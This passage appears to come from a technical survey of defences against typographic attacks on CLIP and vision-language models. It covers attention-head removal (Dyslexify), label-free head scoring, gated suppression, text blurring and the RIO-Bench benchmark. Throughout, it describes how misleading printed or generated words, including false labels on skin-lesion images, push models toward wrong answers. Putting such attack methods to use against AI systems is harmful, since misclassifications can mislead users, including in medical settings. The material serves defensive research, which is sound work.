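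The printed word lowers ViT-B's accuracy by about 27 points, and Dyslexify recovers about 20 of them, or 73%. It recovers 72% or 73% of the loss for ViT-L, H and bigG, but only 60% for ViT-G. Some of the remaining loss may occur because the letters cover part of the picture, but some must occur because the model still reads them, since blurring the text gave better results on this dataset.

The search used printed words on ImageNet-100 pictures, so the photographs of real objects with handwritten labels are a harder test of whether the heads read text in general:

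| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 56.3% → 68.3% | 53.9% → 85.0% | 58.2% → 72.7% |
| ViT-L | 54.4% → 71.0% | 50.6% → 60.6% | 61.8% → 76.4% |
| ViT-H | 53.1% → 68.3% | 45.6% → 72.2% | 49.1% → 70.9% |
| ViT-G | 50.0% → 62.0% | 57.8% → 67.2% | 55.5% → 71.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.0% → 72.9% | 48.3% → 68.3% | 47.3% → 69.1% |

Every model improved on every collection. The gains ranged from 11.9 to 16.6 points on RTA-100 and from 9 to 31 points on Disentangling, which has few objects. The researchers tested both Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix only on ViT-L, where Dyslexify did better on two of the three collections. All these attacks were fixed in advance, because Hufe and colleagues considered it infeasible to optimise typographic attacks against the defence.

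### How much the circuit depends on the data

Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller random sample of images gives nearly the same circuit and comparable robustness. A later experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this only in part. They ran Dyslexify again with attention scores from 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, or about 1,280. Accuracy averaged over the five models was 67.0% on RTA-100, compared with the 68.5% that Hufe and colleagues had reported. It was 67.6% instead of 70.7% on Disentangling and 70.1% instead of 72.2% on the PAINT photographs.

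The averages are close, but the results for individual models differ more. With less data, ViT-H scored 53.9% on Disentangling instead of 72.2%, a difference of 33 photographs, and ViT-bigG scored 55.6% instead of 68.3%. ViT-L and ViT-G each scored about eight points higher. Even on RTA-100, ViT-L lost more than four points and ViT-G gained five. Only ViT-B barely changed on these two collections.

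A greedy search could easily produce such differences. If using less data slightly changes the ranking of the heads, the search tries them in a different order, uses up its budget on different ones and ends with a different circuit. The variation in both directions suggests that several circuits perform about equally well on ImageNet-100 but protect against handwritten labels to different degrees. Someone who applies Dyslexify to a new model should therefore test the resulting circuit on photographs of real attacks instead of relying on the published average.

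The rerun differed from the original in the source of its data as well as the amount. Liu and colleagues sampled from all of ImageNet, while Hufe and colleagues sampled from ImageNet-100. The rerun still confirms the main result, because a separate group obtained large average gains with clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 at 81.3%, about the same as without a defence.

### What the model loses

The accuracy budget applies only to the clean images used in the search. Hufe and colleagues also tested the models on other subjects, using Food-101 (101 kinds of dishes) and Aircraft (100 aeroplane variants). ViT-L's accuracy fell from 90.48% to 89.31% on Food-101 and from 36.36% to 34.62% on Aircraft. These losses of 1.17 and 1.74 points exceed the budget, although the model lost only 0.24 points on ImageNet-100. ViT-H, G and bigG lost at most 0.7 points on either dataset.

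ViT-L also had the largest share of its heads removed, about one in ten. With the smaller circuit from the first version, its accuracy on food had risen by 0.06 points and its accuracy on aircraft had changed by only 0.15. Removing the larger circuit thus appears to have lowered accuracy by a point or more on each dataset. The additional heads may help with fine visual distinctions, or they may read useful text, such as an airline's name on a fuselage. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right. Either way, it makes sense for a user who cares about aeroplanes to include them in the clean set for the search.

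The larger cost is the one the method intends. Hufe and colleagues measured it on IIIT5K, the collection of cropped words that Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau had also used. The model had to pick the right word from a list, which was either short or of medium length:

| Model | Short list | Medium list |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 29.2% → 11.4% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 35.8% → 15.3% |
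| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 35.0% → 26.4% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% | 37.3% → 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 45.1% → 29.4% |

The losses range from about 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the defended models are unsuitable for tasks that require reading, and recommend them for uses where the harm from misleading text would outweigh the benefit of useful text.

The table also shows that the models can still read to some extent. ViT-H keeps about four-fifths of its original accuracy on the short list, while ViT-B lost more than half of its reading accuracy. Yet ViT-H recovered as large a share of its losses on ImageNet-100-Typo as ViT-B did, so a model apparently doesn't need to lose most of its ability to read to resist a printed word. One reason may be that a cropped word fills the whole image, so even a weak trace of the letters can determine the answer, whereas on an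 attacked photograph the same trace has to outweigh the object.

### A test on skin lesions

Classifying medical images seldom requires reading text, and a wrong answer can be dangerous. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of OpenCLIP ViT-L for classifying skin lesions. They added false labels to the images, for example to make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign. For the search, they replaced ImageNet-100 with ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, and an attacked copy of it. They kept the one-point budget and the limit of ten skipped heads.

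| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (benign or malignant) | 77.80% → 77.47% | 55.19% → 70.92% |
| Melanoma | 84.10% → 84.40% | 62.10% → 81.40% |
| BCN20k (eight diagnoses) | 31.99% → 32.49% | 19.65% → 26.46% |
| HAM10k (seven diagnoses) | 35.66% → 40.20% | 19.48% → 24.42% |

On the Melanoma dataset, Dyslexify recovered 19.3 of the 22 points lost to the attack, without reducing accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on the clean HAM10k images rose by 4.5 points, perhaps because heads that specialise in text contribute mostly noise when the picture shows only skin. But ISIC2019 includes images from both HAM10k and BCN20k, so good results on those two are weaker evidence that the circuit works on images from other hospitals.

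The figures also don't justify using the model for diagnosis. With or without the defence, it picks the correct diagnosis from seven or eight options less than half the time. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, although a missed melanoma is far more dangerous. The experiment does show that the method can work on a specialised model if the user has labelled images from the same field.

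Hufe and colleagues also trained their probes on WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for chest X-rays, and could read added words more accurately from its class token than from the lesion model's. They suggest that the difference comes from the training images, because X-rays often carry printed marks such as an "R" for the right side of the body. This fits the idea that CLIP learns to read from writing in its training data. It also means that an X-ray model may have a legitimate use for some of the heads that Dyslexify would remove.

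### Running time

The search repeatedly runs the model with different heads switched off, so it needs no gradients. On one Nvidia H200 GPU, using the whole ImageNet-100 training split, it took about 64 minutes for ViT-B, 6.5 hours for ViT-L and 6.7 hours for ViT-H. Defense-Prefix took nearly four times as long for ViT-B and about as long for ViT-L. The search time depends on the number of heads it tries as well as the size of the model, which may be why ViT-L took almost as long as the larger ViT-H.

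The search also needs little memory because it stores no gradients. Hufe and colleagues ran it for all five models, including those with more than a billion parameters, on an older graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The search runs once per model, and the finished model classifies images as fast as before. Although the method is training-free, the search needs the true class of every image to measure accuracy. The label-free methods of 2026 were designed to remove this requirement.

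### Systems that use the patch tokens

Dyslexify protects the class token, which is enough for zero-shot classification and image search because both use only the final image embedding, but not for systems that also take CLIP's patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues give the examples of LLaVA, which is an LVLM, and IP-Adapter, which lets a user guide an image generator with a picture. In such a system, the circuit's heads no longer copy the word "iPod" into the class token, but the language model or generator can still get it from the tokens for the patches that show the note on the apple.

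Some image encoders have no class token, and LVLMs often rely on the patch tokens alone, so shifting a head's attention onto the class token is not an option. For these models, Liu and colleagues set the head's whole output to zero, which also stops it from updating the patch tokens. This changes more of the model than Dyslexify does, because the head's updates to the patch tokens may include useful information unrelated to reading. It also cannot remove the writing completely, because the patch tokens contain the letters before any head acts on them, and a language model trained to read text in images may need little more than those tokens.

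## Finding the text-reading heads without labels (2026)

Dyslexify ranks attention heads by how much they attend to text, then selects which to remove by repeatedly measuring accuracy on labelled images. Liu and colleagues replaced that greedy search with a more informative score and a fixed cut-off. Scoring the heads this way needs no class labels, only ordinary images to which a program has added text in known places. Dyslexify also used text added at a known position to rank the heads, so the main changes are in what the score measures and how heads are selected after the ranking.

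### What a head copies from the text

Liu and colleagues measure where a head attends and use its value vectors to measure what it copies from the text. The value vector $v_j$ of patch $j$ contains what the head can copy from that patch, and has 64 numbers in ViT-B. The head's output for the class token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight $A_j$.

To test for one kind of information, they choose a direction $u$ in this 64-dimensional space and measure the value vectors along it:

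$$V_j = v_j \cdot u, \qquad F = \sum_j A_j V_j$$

$V_j$ is the amount of this information in patch $j$, and $F$ is the amount in the head's output. They then calculate how $F$ would change if the head attended slightly more to patch $j$. The attention weights come from raw scores $s_j$ through a softmax, so raising one score increases that patch's weight and lowers all the others. The effect on $F$ is

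$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

This attribution is large when the head both attends strongly to a patch and the patch contains more of the information than the head's output already does. It is near zero if the head gives the patch almost no attention or would copy nearly the same information from any other patch.

In an invented example, a head attends equally to a note and to the apple it is stuck on, and $u$ is a direction that represents writing. $F$ is 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.5, or 1.35:

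| Token | Attention weight $A$ | Amount of writing $V$ | Attribution $A(V-F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0 | −0.270 |
| Patch with the note | 0.3 | 3 | 0.495 |
| Patch with the apple | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.045 |
| Background patch | 0.2 | 0 | −0.270 |

The attention weights alone would not distinguish the note from the apple, but the attribution of the note is eleven times as large.

Liu and colleagues turn these attributions into a normalised text attribution score. They set negative attributions to zero, then calculate the average $m_{\text{text}}$ over the patches with text and the average $m_{\text{other}}$ over the remaining patches, leaving out the class token. The score is

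$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{other}}}$$

In the example, $m_{\text{text}}$ is 0.495 and $m_{\text{other}}$ is half of 0.045, so the score is 0.96. A head that treated text like the rest of the image would score about 0.5, no matter how much of the image the text covered.

### Why random directions can work inside one head

The formula needs a direction $u$, but nobody knows in advance which directions represent writing. A sparse autoencoder could learn them, but it would have to be trained first. Liu and colleagues instead draw random directions, 16 for every dimension, which gives 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions. They average the score over all directions and images.

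Their argument for random directions divides each value vector into the writing it contains and everything else, which they call interference. A random direction is useful if the writing stands out along it from the interference on every patch. How often this happens depends on $r$, the strength of the strongest interference on any patch divided by the strength of the weakest writing on a text patch. If we leave out a safety margin in their formula, the probability for one direction is about

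$$p \approx N^{-2r^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches. If the interference is half as strong as the writing, about 1 direction in 14 is useful, and about 40 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the two are equally strong, it takes about 115,000 draws. (The true numbers are several times higher, because the formula overestimates the probability.)

This is why the method works on single heads instead of the whole residual stream. Suppose the interference within one head is half as strong as the writing, and the other 11 heads in the layer add equally strong, unrelated interference. The combined interference is then about 3.5 times as strong as in one head, because the squares of the strengths add. By the same formula, finding a useful direction would take more than 100 trillion draws. A single head's value vectors leave out most of what the other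 heads carry, so a thousand draws may be enough.

However, the argument implies only that some of the random directions will be useful, while the score averages over all of them. Each direction is as likely as its opposite. Reversing $u$ in the example makes the note's attribution negative and the score 0, so the pair averages 0.48, no higher than for a head that treats text like anything else. Real text covers several patches with different letters, so if a head copies a lot from these patches, some of them can stand out in either direction. The averaged score therefore probably measures how much varied information a head takes from text patches, rather than how well it matches a single "writing" direction.

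### Choosing the heads

Liu and colleagues added text in random fonts and colours to 1,280 images from ImageNet's training set, placing it along a randomly chosen edge of each image. Varying the edge removes the advantage that Dyslexify's score gives to heads that always attend to the bottom of the image.

They scored only the heads in the last 20% of layers, because earlier work had found that concepts emerge late in the network. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) used another method to identify a head specialised in letters in OpenCLIP's ViT-L, and that head also lies in this range. In ViT-B, the restriction leaves only the last two layers and excludes the layer 6 head that scored highest in Dyslexify.

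The method removes every head whose score lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the average for its layer. The default for $z$ is 1, but users can choose another value with a small validation set. To remove a head, the method makes the class token attend only to itself in that head, so the head copies nothing from the patches. This is the attention shift that Hufe and colleagues used to test their circuit, with $\alpha$ set to 1. Dyslexify itself instead sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero. Finding the heads took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Dyslexify's search took an hour or more on a newer GPU and used far more images.

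Liu and colleagues tested three cut-offs on ViT-H, using RTA-100 for the attacks and ImageNet-100 for clean accuracy:

| Cut-off $z$ | Heads removed | Attacked accuracy | Text confusion rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Removing the four highest-scoring heads produces more than half of the gain and does not lower accuracy on clean images. Removing 11 more raises accuracy on attacked images by another 9.8 points and lowers it on clean images by 0.6 points, which improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of images contain attack text.

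Removing 24 heads instead of 15 lowers the text confusion rate by another 1.4 points, but accuracy under attack falls slightly. The model predicts the written word less often and gives other wrong answers in its place. Choosing the cut-off by text confusion alone would therefore remove nine heads too many.

The cut-off is relative to each layer, so it doesn't test whether a layer contains any text-reading heads. If scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of heads would exceed a $z$ of 1 in any layer. ViT-H has 96 heads in the layers that Liu and colleagues examined, and 16% of 96 is about 15, the number they removed. The small drop in accuracy on clean images suggests that this is a reasonable number for ViT-H, but another model might have more or fewer text-reading heads.

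### Gains over the undefended models

The defence improved attacked accuracy for all five OpenCLIP models on every test set. In the table, all figures are percentages, and the column for text confusion refers to RTA-100:

| Model | Clean accuracy | RTA-100 | Text confusion | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | IN-100-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.8 → 74.2 | 56.3 → 68.7 | 30.8 → 12.6 | 52.2 → 88.3 | 60.2 → 73.8 | 54.6 → 74.2 |
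| ViT-L | 80.0 → 79.8 | 54.6 → 68.9 | 39.0 → 21.2 | 51.7 → 68.3 | 61.2 → 68.9 | 58.2 → 74.9 |
| ViT-H | 83.8 → 82.9 | 53.4 → 76.2 | 42.0 → 14.4 | 46.1 → 82.2 | 49.5 → 75.7 | 56.6 → 79.1 |
| ViT-G | 83.8 → 83.3 | 50.3 → 68.8 | 45.8 → 23.4 | 58.3 → 81.7 | 53.4 → 75.7 | 57.0 → 76.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.3 → 84.6 | 61.0 → 75.7 | 32.5 → 15.3 | 48.3 → 72.8 | 49.5 → 79.6 | 62.3 → 80.6 |

ViT-H had the largest gain on RTA-100, 22.8 points. Its text confusion rate fell by 27.6 points, so roughly five in six of the answers that no longer named the written word became correct. No model lost as much as one point of clean accuracy, though ViT-H lost 0.9. In the cut-off test, ViT-H lost 0.5 points with the default setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here.

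Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four sets of random directions. On RTA-100, the standard deviation of attacked accuracy was at most 0.2 points. Results on the small photograph collections varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ViT-bigG on the PAINT photographs. ViT-bigG's average accuracy on those photographs was 75.0%, below the 79.6% in the main results, so its gain is more likely to be about 25 points than 30.

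### IN-100-Text

The existing collections mostly contain tags, sticky notes or words printed flat over a picture. Liu and colleagues made IN-100-Text to cover text that looks like part of the scene. They used Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to add a wrong class name to each of the 5,000 validation images of an ImageNet-100 selection. They instructed the model to add a particular type of text, displaying a particular word, next to the object in the picture.

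The text takes seven forms: neon signs, comic speech balloons, street signs, billboards, engraved metal plates, sculpted 3D lettering and obvious watermarks. The word is chosen at random from the other 99 classes. The edits visibly changed 16.3% of the pixels on average (median 11.5%).

The defence raised accuracy on these images by 17 to 23 points, although the program that located the heads had only added plain text along the edges of pictures. This suggests that the heads respond to many forms of lettering. However, the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy on IN-100-Text is not a reliable measure of the damage done by the text. An image editor can misspell the word or alter the object, and it may redraw the object more clearly because the instruction names it. The clean images also come from a different release of ImageNet-100, which may not contain the same classes.

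### Learning the directions with a transcoder

In a later paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same six researchers learned the directions instead of drawing them at random. They used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a network component's output from that component's input, rather than reconstructing its own input.

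Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate the MLPs of language models. Their transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP, $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty on the feature activations $z$. The features therefore describe what the component does with its input, and not only what the input contains. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found an understandable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

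The CLIP version imitates a layer's attention instead of its MLP. It receives the output of every head and predicts what the heads together add to the residual stream. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. A single decoder then combines the features of all heads:

$$z = \sigma\big([W_1x_1, \dots, W_hx_h] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

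Here $x_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $W_i$ its encoder, $\sigma$ keeps only the 128 largest activations, and $\hat{o}$ is the predicted contribution of the layer's attention. The researchers trained one transcoder for each layer in the last 20% of the network, using ImageNet images without their labels. The transcoders are only for analysis, and the defended model does not use them to classify images.

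### Two ways to locate the heads

The researchers scored the heads in two ways. One method uses the earlier attribution formula, but replaces the random direction with each feature's encoder vector and averages the scores over all of a head's features.

The other needs no added text. It uses the Clarity Score from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which measures how similar the images are that activate a feature most strongly. For a feature with $N$ such images, whose CLIP embeddings are $e_1$ to $e_N$, it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

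$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats has a high Clarity Score because its images all show similar cats. A feature for lettering may respond to a camera lens, a book cover and a street sign, which have little in common except writing, so its score is low. The method removes heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

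This works only if the writing in the images varies. CLIP gives images containing the same word similar embeddings, which is the weakness that typographic attacks exploit. When the words added to the scoring images came from a list of only five, the Clarity Score became almost useless. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, avoided the problem.

To check both scores, they removed each head on its own and measured how much attacked accuracy recovered. They then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by this measured effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation:

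| Score used to rank the heads | ViT-B | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, one encoder per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text attribution, one encoder for all heads | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Text attribution, no transcoder | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Clarity Score, one encoder per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity Score, one encoder for all heads | 0.494 | 0.116 |

Ranking by text attribution was more accurate without the transcoder. The transcoder is useful mainly for the Clarity Score, which needs features and works much better when each feature belongs to a single head. Even the best ranking for ViT-H agrees only moderately with the measured effects, although a rough ranking may be enough to choose a group of heads.

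The researchers also tested what the text attribution score responds to by replacing the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The ranking of the heads barely changed in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.978) and remained similar in ViT-H (0.794), so the selected heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it spells anything. In ViT-B, a plain or blank strip along the edge gave a ranking that matched the measured effects almost as well as real words did, so some of the heads selected in this smaller model may attend to borders in general. In ViT-H, strips without letters gave a much worse ranking than text.

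### Suppressing a head only when it is active

Removing a head for every image is unnecessary if most images contain no text, and harmful if the head has other uses. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found that the heads most responsible for transcribing text in Qwen3-VL, an LVLM, also attended to a mouse when the prompt was about the animal.

The researchers therefore added a gate that decides for each image whether to suppress a head. It measures $\varphi$, the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token. For each head, they first calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this length on clean images. The gate suppresses the head only if

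$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

For example, with a threshold $\theta$ of 1, a head with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 stays on until its contribution exceeds 12. Computing $\varphi$ adds very little to the running time.

The table gives averages over the five models. The last column refers to a set of generated images made in the same way as IN-100-Text:

| Heads chosen by | Suppression | Clean accuracy | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | Generated text |
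|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Text attribution | Always | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Text attribution | Gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Clarity Score | Always | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score | Gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The gate makes little difference to clean accuracy when text attribution selects the heads, because there is little loss to recover. When the Clarity Score selects them, the gate recovers almost a point on average, about two-thirds of which comes from ViT-bigG. That model lost 3.3 points with constant suppression, far more than a one-point budget allows, but only 0.4 with the gate. The gate also raised the model's accuracy on the generated images from 75.2% to 76.9%, so the Clarity Score had probably selected some heads that help recognise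 objects.

Only the Clarity Score with constant suppression, the version with this large loss, is fully label-free. The researchers chose the gate's threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked images, which requires labels, and they tuned the cut-off for text attribution on a small attacked subset of ImageNet-100.

Removing heads at random was a much worse defence on average. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On the generated images, the average effect of removing a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points for ViT-B to a gain of 7.9 for ViT-H, and average clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Removing the chosen heads worked better than removing even the best random set for every model, though only by 0.2 points for ViT-bigG.

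The largest gain, 46.9 points, was for ViT-H on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2% with the Clarity Score. Liu and colleagues had reported 46.1% for the same undefended model, probably because their set of pictures was different. Both papers give the set's size as 171 pictures, but the percentages in the earlier paper fit whole numbers out of 180, and those in the later one fit whole numbers out of 160. Twenty objects with eight attacks each would make 160 pictures. Every undefended model classifies 19 or 20 more pictures correctly on the larger set, so the extra 20 are almost certainly photographs of the objects without a false label. The two papers' results on Disentangling are therefore not directly comparable.

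The researchers acknowledge that suppressing these heads must also reduce the model's ability to read useful text, but they did not measure by how much.

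## Blurring or replacing the text, and models that must still read (2025–2026)

Removing attention heads makes CLIP worse at reading, a loss that the researchers who propose it accept. If the model does not need to read, another option is to leave it unchanged and blur the text in the image. This requires only a program that finds text and another that blurs it, and on printed words it works better than removing heads. Blurring does not solve the problem for an LVLM, because its user may ask about an object and then about the writing next to it. For these models, researchers have tried further training, head removal, and replacing the text with harmless words.

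### Blurring text before CLIP classifies the image

Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with blurring at a reviewer's suggestion. They used PaddleOCR, a text-recognition toolkit, to draw a box around each piece of text, then applied a Gaussian blur only inside the boxes. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 51 by 51 pixel square around it, which smudges letters of ordinary size.

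The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo, the pictures with a printed wrong class name. The last two columns give the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that each defence recovers:

| Model | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Blur | Heads removed | Both | Recovered by blur | Recovered by head removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.36% | 46.94% | 68.52% | 66.84% | 67.86% | 79% | 73% |
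| ViT-L | 79.76% | 51.90% | 75.12% | 72.22% | 74.30% | 83% | 73% |
| ViT-H | 83.74% | 54.08% | 79.98% | 75.34% | 80.00% | 87% | 72% |
| ViT-G | 83.24% | 46.70% | 79.56% | 68.76% | 78.48% | 90% | 60% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.06% | 61.90% | 80.84% | 78.64% | 80.52% | 82% | 72% |

For ViT-H, the printed words lower accuracy by 29.66 points. Blurring recovers 25.90 of these points and head removal recovers 21.26. Blurring outperforms head removal for all five models, by 1.7 points (ViT-B) to 10.8 points (ViT-G). It changes accuracy on clean images by at most 0.28 points. However, ImageNet-100 rarely requires reading, so this result doesn't show what happens when the blurred text would have been useful.

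Combining blurring with head removal gives no consistent benefit. The combination beats blurring alone only for ViT-H, by 0.02 points, or one picture in 5,000. For the other models it is 0.3 to 1.1 points worse. Once the letters are illegible, the text-reading heads have little to copy, so removing them does little except slightly lower ordinary accuracy. Head removal could still help when the detector misses a word, but the results suggest that the detector seldom missed one on these images.

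The test is easy for the detector because the words are in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial and lie flat on the picture. Handwriting on a tag two metres from the camera is harder to find, and Hufe and colleagues report no results for blurring on the photograph collections. Any word the detector misses keeps its full effect on CLIP. Head removal doesn't depend on a detector, and it improved accuracy on all the photograph collections.

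Blurring also slows classification, because the detector must process every image first, whereas Dyslexify adds no delay. Hufe and colleagues also point out that blurring gives no insight into how the model works. That matters to researchers but not much to users who only want correct labels. For those users, blurring has the advantages of needing no labelled images or access to the model's weights and being easy to switch off when the text matters.

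### A benchmark for reading and ignoring

Unlike CLIP's user, an LVLM's user can specify whether an apple or the note on it matters, for example by asking "What fruit is this?" or "What does the note say?" A good model should ignore the note when answering the first question and read it when answering the second. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read or Ignore?* that testing models only with questions about objects rewards them for ignoring all text. Their example is a car that has to read the speed limit but must not let a misleading word make it stop.

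Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, asks both kinds of question about the same scene. It starts from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the text in them. The photographs come from Open Images, a collection that also has labels for the objects, so the researchers could write object questions for the same pictures. Each picture appears with and without an added misleading word, which gives four combinations:

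| Question | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| About an object | Name the object | Name the object and ignore the added word |
| About text | Read the original text | Read the original text and ignore the added word |

The validation set has 3,166 pictures. In the multiple-choice object questions, the model picks the object in the picture from four options. The three wrong options come from the Open Images class hierarchy and differ in how closely they are related to the right answer. The attack prints one of them at a random place that doesn't cover any existing text. The attack is "hard" if it prints the most closely related option, "medium" if it prints the second closest and "easy" if it prints the most distant.

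Attacks on questions about text in an image need a different kind of word, because the model has to read something even without an attack. Waseda and colleagues used the language model Llama-3 to write a short phrase that was a plausible but wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop". They divided the possible positions for the phrase into three groups by distance from the text that answers the question. They used the farthest group for easy attacks and the middle group for hard ones. They discarded the nearest group because even people might not know which text the question meant.

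RIO-Bench does not combine reading and ignoring into one score. It reports accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and, for text questions, agreement with the answers of ten people, where three matching answers are enough for full marks. A third measure covers open-ended object questions, in which the model lists what it can see. A program uses CLIP's text encoder to find the five class names closest to the model's answer, and calculates

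$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{a true class is among the five}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{the attack word is among the five}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Listing the real object without the attack word usually scores 1, listing both scores 0, and listing only the attack word scores −1. The measure is harsh on hard attacks, because a correct answer may lie close to the name of a related object that the model never mentioned.

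Separate scores show whether a defence has made a model worse at reading. But they are averages over all pictures, so they don't show how often the model answers both questions about the *same* picture correctly, which the car in the example needs it to do.

### Training an LVLM to choose

Waseda and colleagues compared three defences. The first, a prompting method from 2024, has the model describe the image's visual details before answering, which roughly doubles the running time. The other two fine-tune the model on 16,000 examples from RIO-Bench's training set using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. "Ignore-text" training uses only attacked object questions. "Read-or-ignore" training, which the researchers propose, uses equal numbers of attacked object questions and attacked text questions.

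The results for Qwen3-VL, an LVLM with about 8 billion parameters, show the difference. The attacked columns average over the difficulty levels, and the open-ended column uses the score defined above, multiplied by 100:

| Defence | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Objects, attacked, open-ended | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 72.4% | 29.4 | 84.0% | 78.9% |
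| Prompting | 96.2% | 64.0% | 31.8 | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Ignore-text training | 97.9% | 98.7% | 54.0 | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Read-or-ignore training | 98.1% | 98.7% | 52.8 | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training the model to ignore text almost eliminates its errors on object questions under attack, but lowers its score on clean text questions by 15.5 points. Training on both kinds of question gives the same robustness without that loss. The prompting method helps four of the other five models, but it makes this one worse at reading and more vulnerable to the attack on multiple-choice questions.

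A model trained only to ignore text can fail to answer questions about text. After this training, LLaVA-1.5 answered "computer monitor" when asked to read the text on a computer. Its attention maps showed that it still attended to both the real label, "iMac", and the added word, "dell". It had apparently learned to name an object whatever the question.

The near-perfect scores on attacked multiple-choice questions should be read with some caution. With read-or-ignore training, four of the six models scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, although the attack adds only misleading information. Qwen3-VL scored 99.4% on the hard attacks, 98.3% on the easy ones and 98.1% on clean images. A likely reason is that the printed word is always one of the wrong options, so a model that has learned this can rule it out. That helps most when the printed word is the option most easily confused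 with the right answer. RIO-Bench has no images on which the added word names the right object, so it can't show whether the trained models would also reject a true label.

On open-ended questions, which offer no options to rule out, the trained model scores lower under attack (52.8) than on clean images (60.0). But its score under attack is still far above the untrained model's 29.4, so training does more than teach the model to exploit the multiple-choice format.

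Waseda and colleagues also tested the trained models on other datasets. The score of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the series, rose from 73.9% to 98.0% on Typo-D, another set of attacked images with object questions. Its average on four sets of diagrams, charts, documents and infographics fell only from 85.1% to 84.7%, while ignore-text training lowered it to 77.6%. Typo-D has only two options per question, and the trained model again did better on the attacked images than on the clean ones (94.5%), so the same shortcut may explain part of the gain.

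To find out which part of an LVLM learns to choose, the researchers trained the image encoder and the language model separately. For Qwen2.5-VL, training only the language model raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 65.9% to 98.5%, while training only the image encoder lowered it to 62.3%. For LLaVA-1.5, training only the image encoder raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 73.7% to 83.8% but lowered accuracy on clean text questions from 49.5% to 41.7%.

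This makes sense because an ordinary image encoder doesn't receive the question, so it produces the same tokens whether the user wants the fruit or the note. It can only pass the text on or suppress it in both cases. LIVE, the encoder that takes an instruction, avoids this. Mao and colleagues printed the name of one ImageNet class on pictures of another, and found that the instruction could make the embedding represent either the object or the word.

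### Removing heads inside an LVLM

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 images of real-world attacks and found that LVLMs were especially vulnerable when their image encoders were. This gave some reason to expect that defending an encoder such as CLIP would also make the LVLM built on it more robust.

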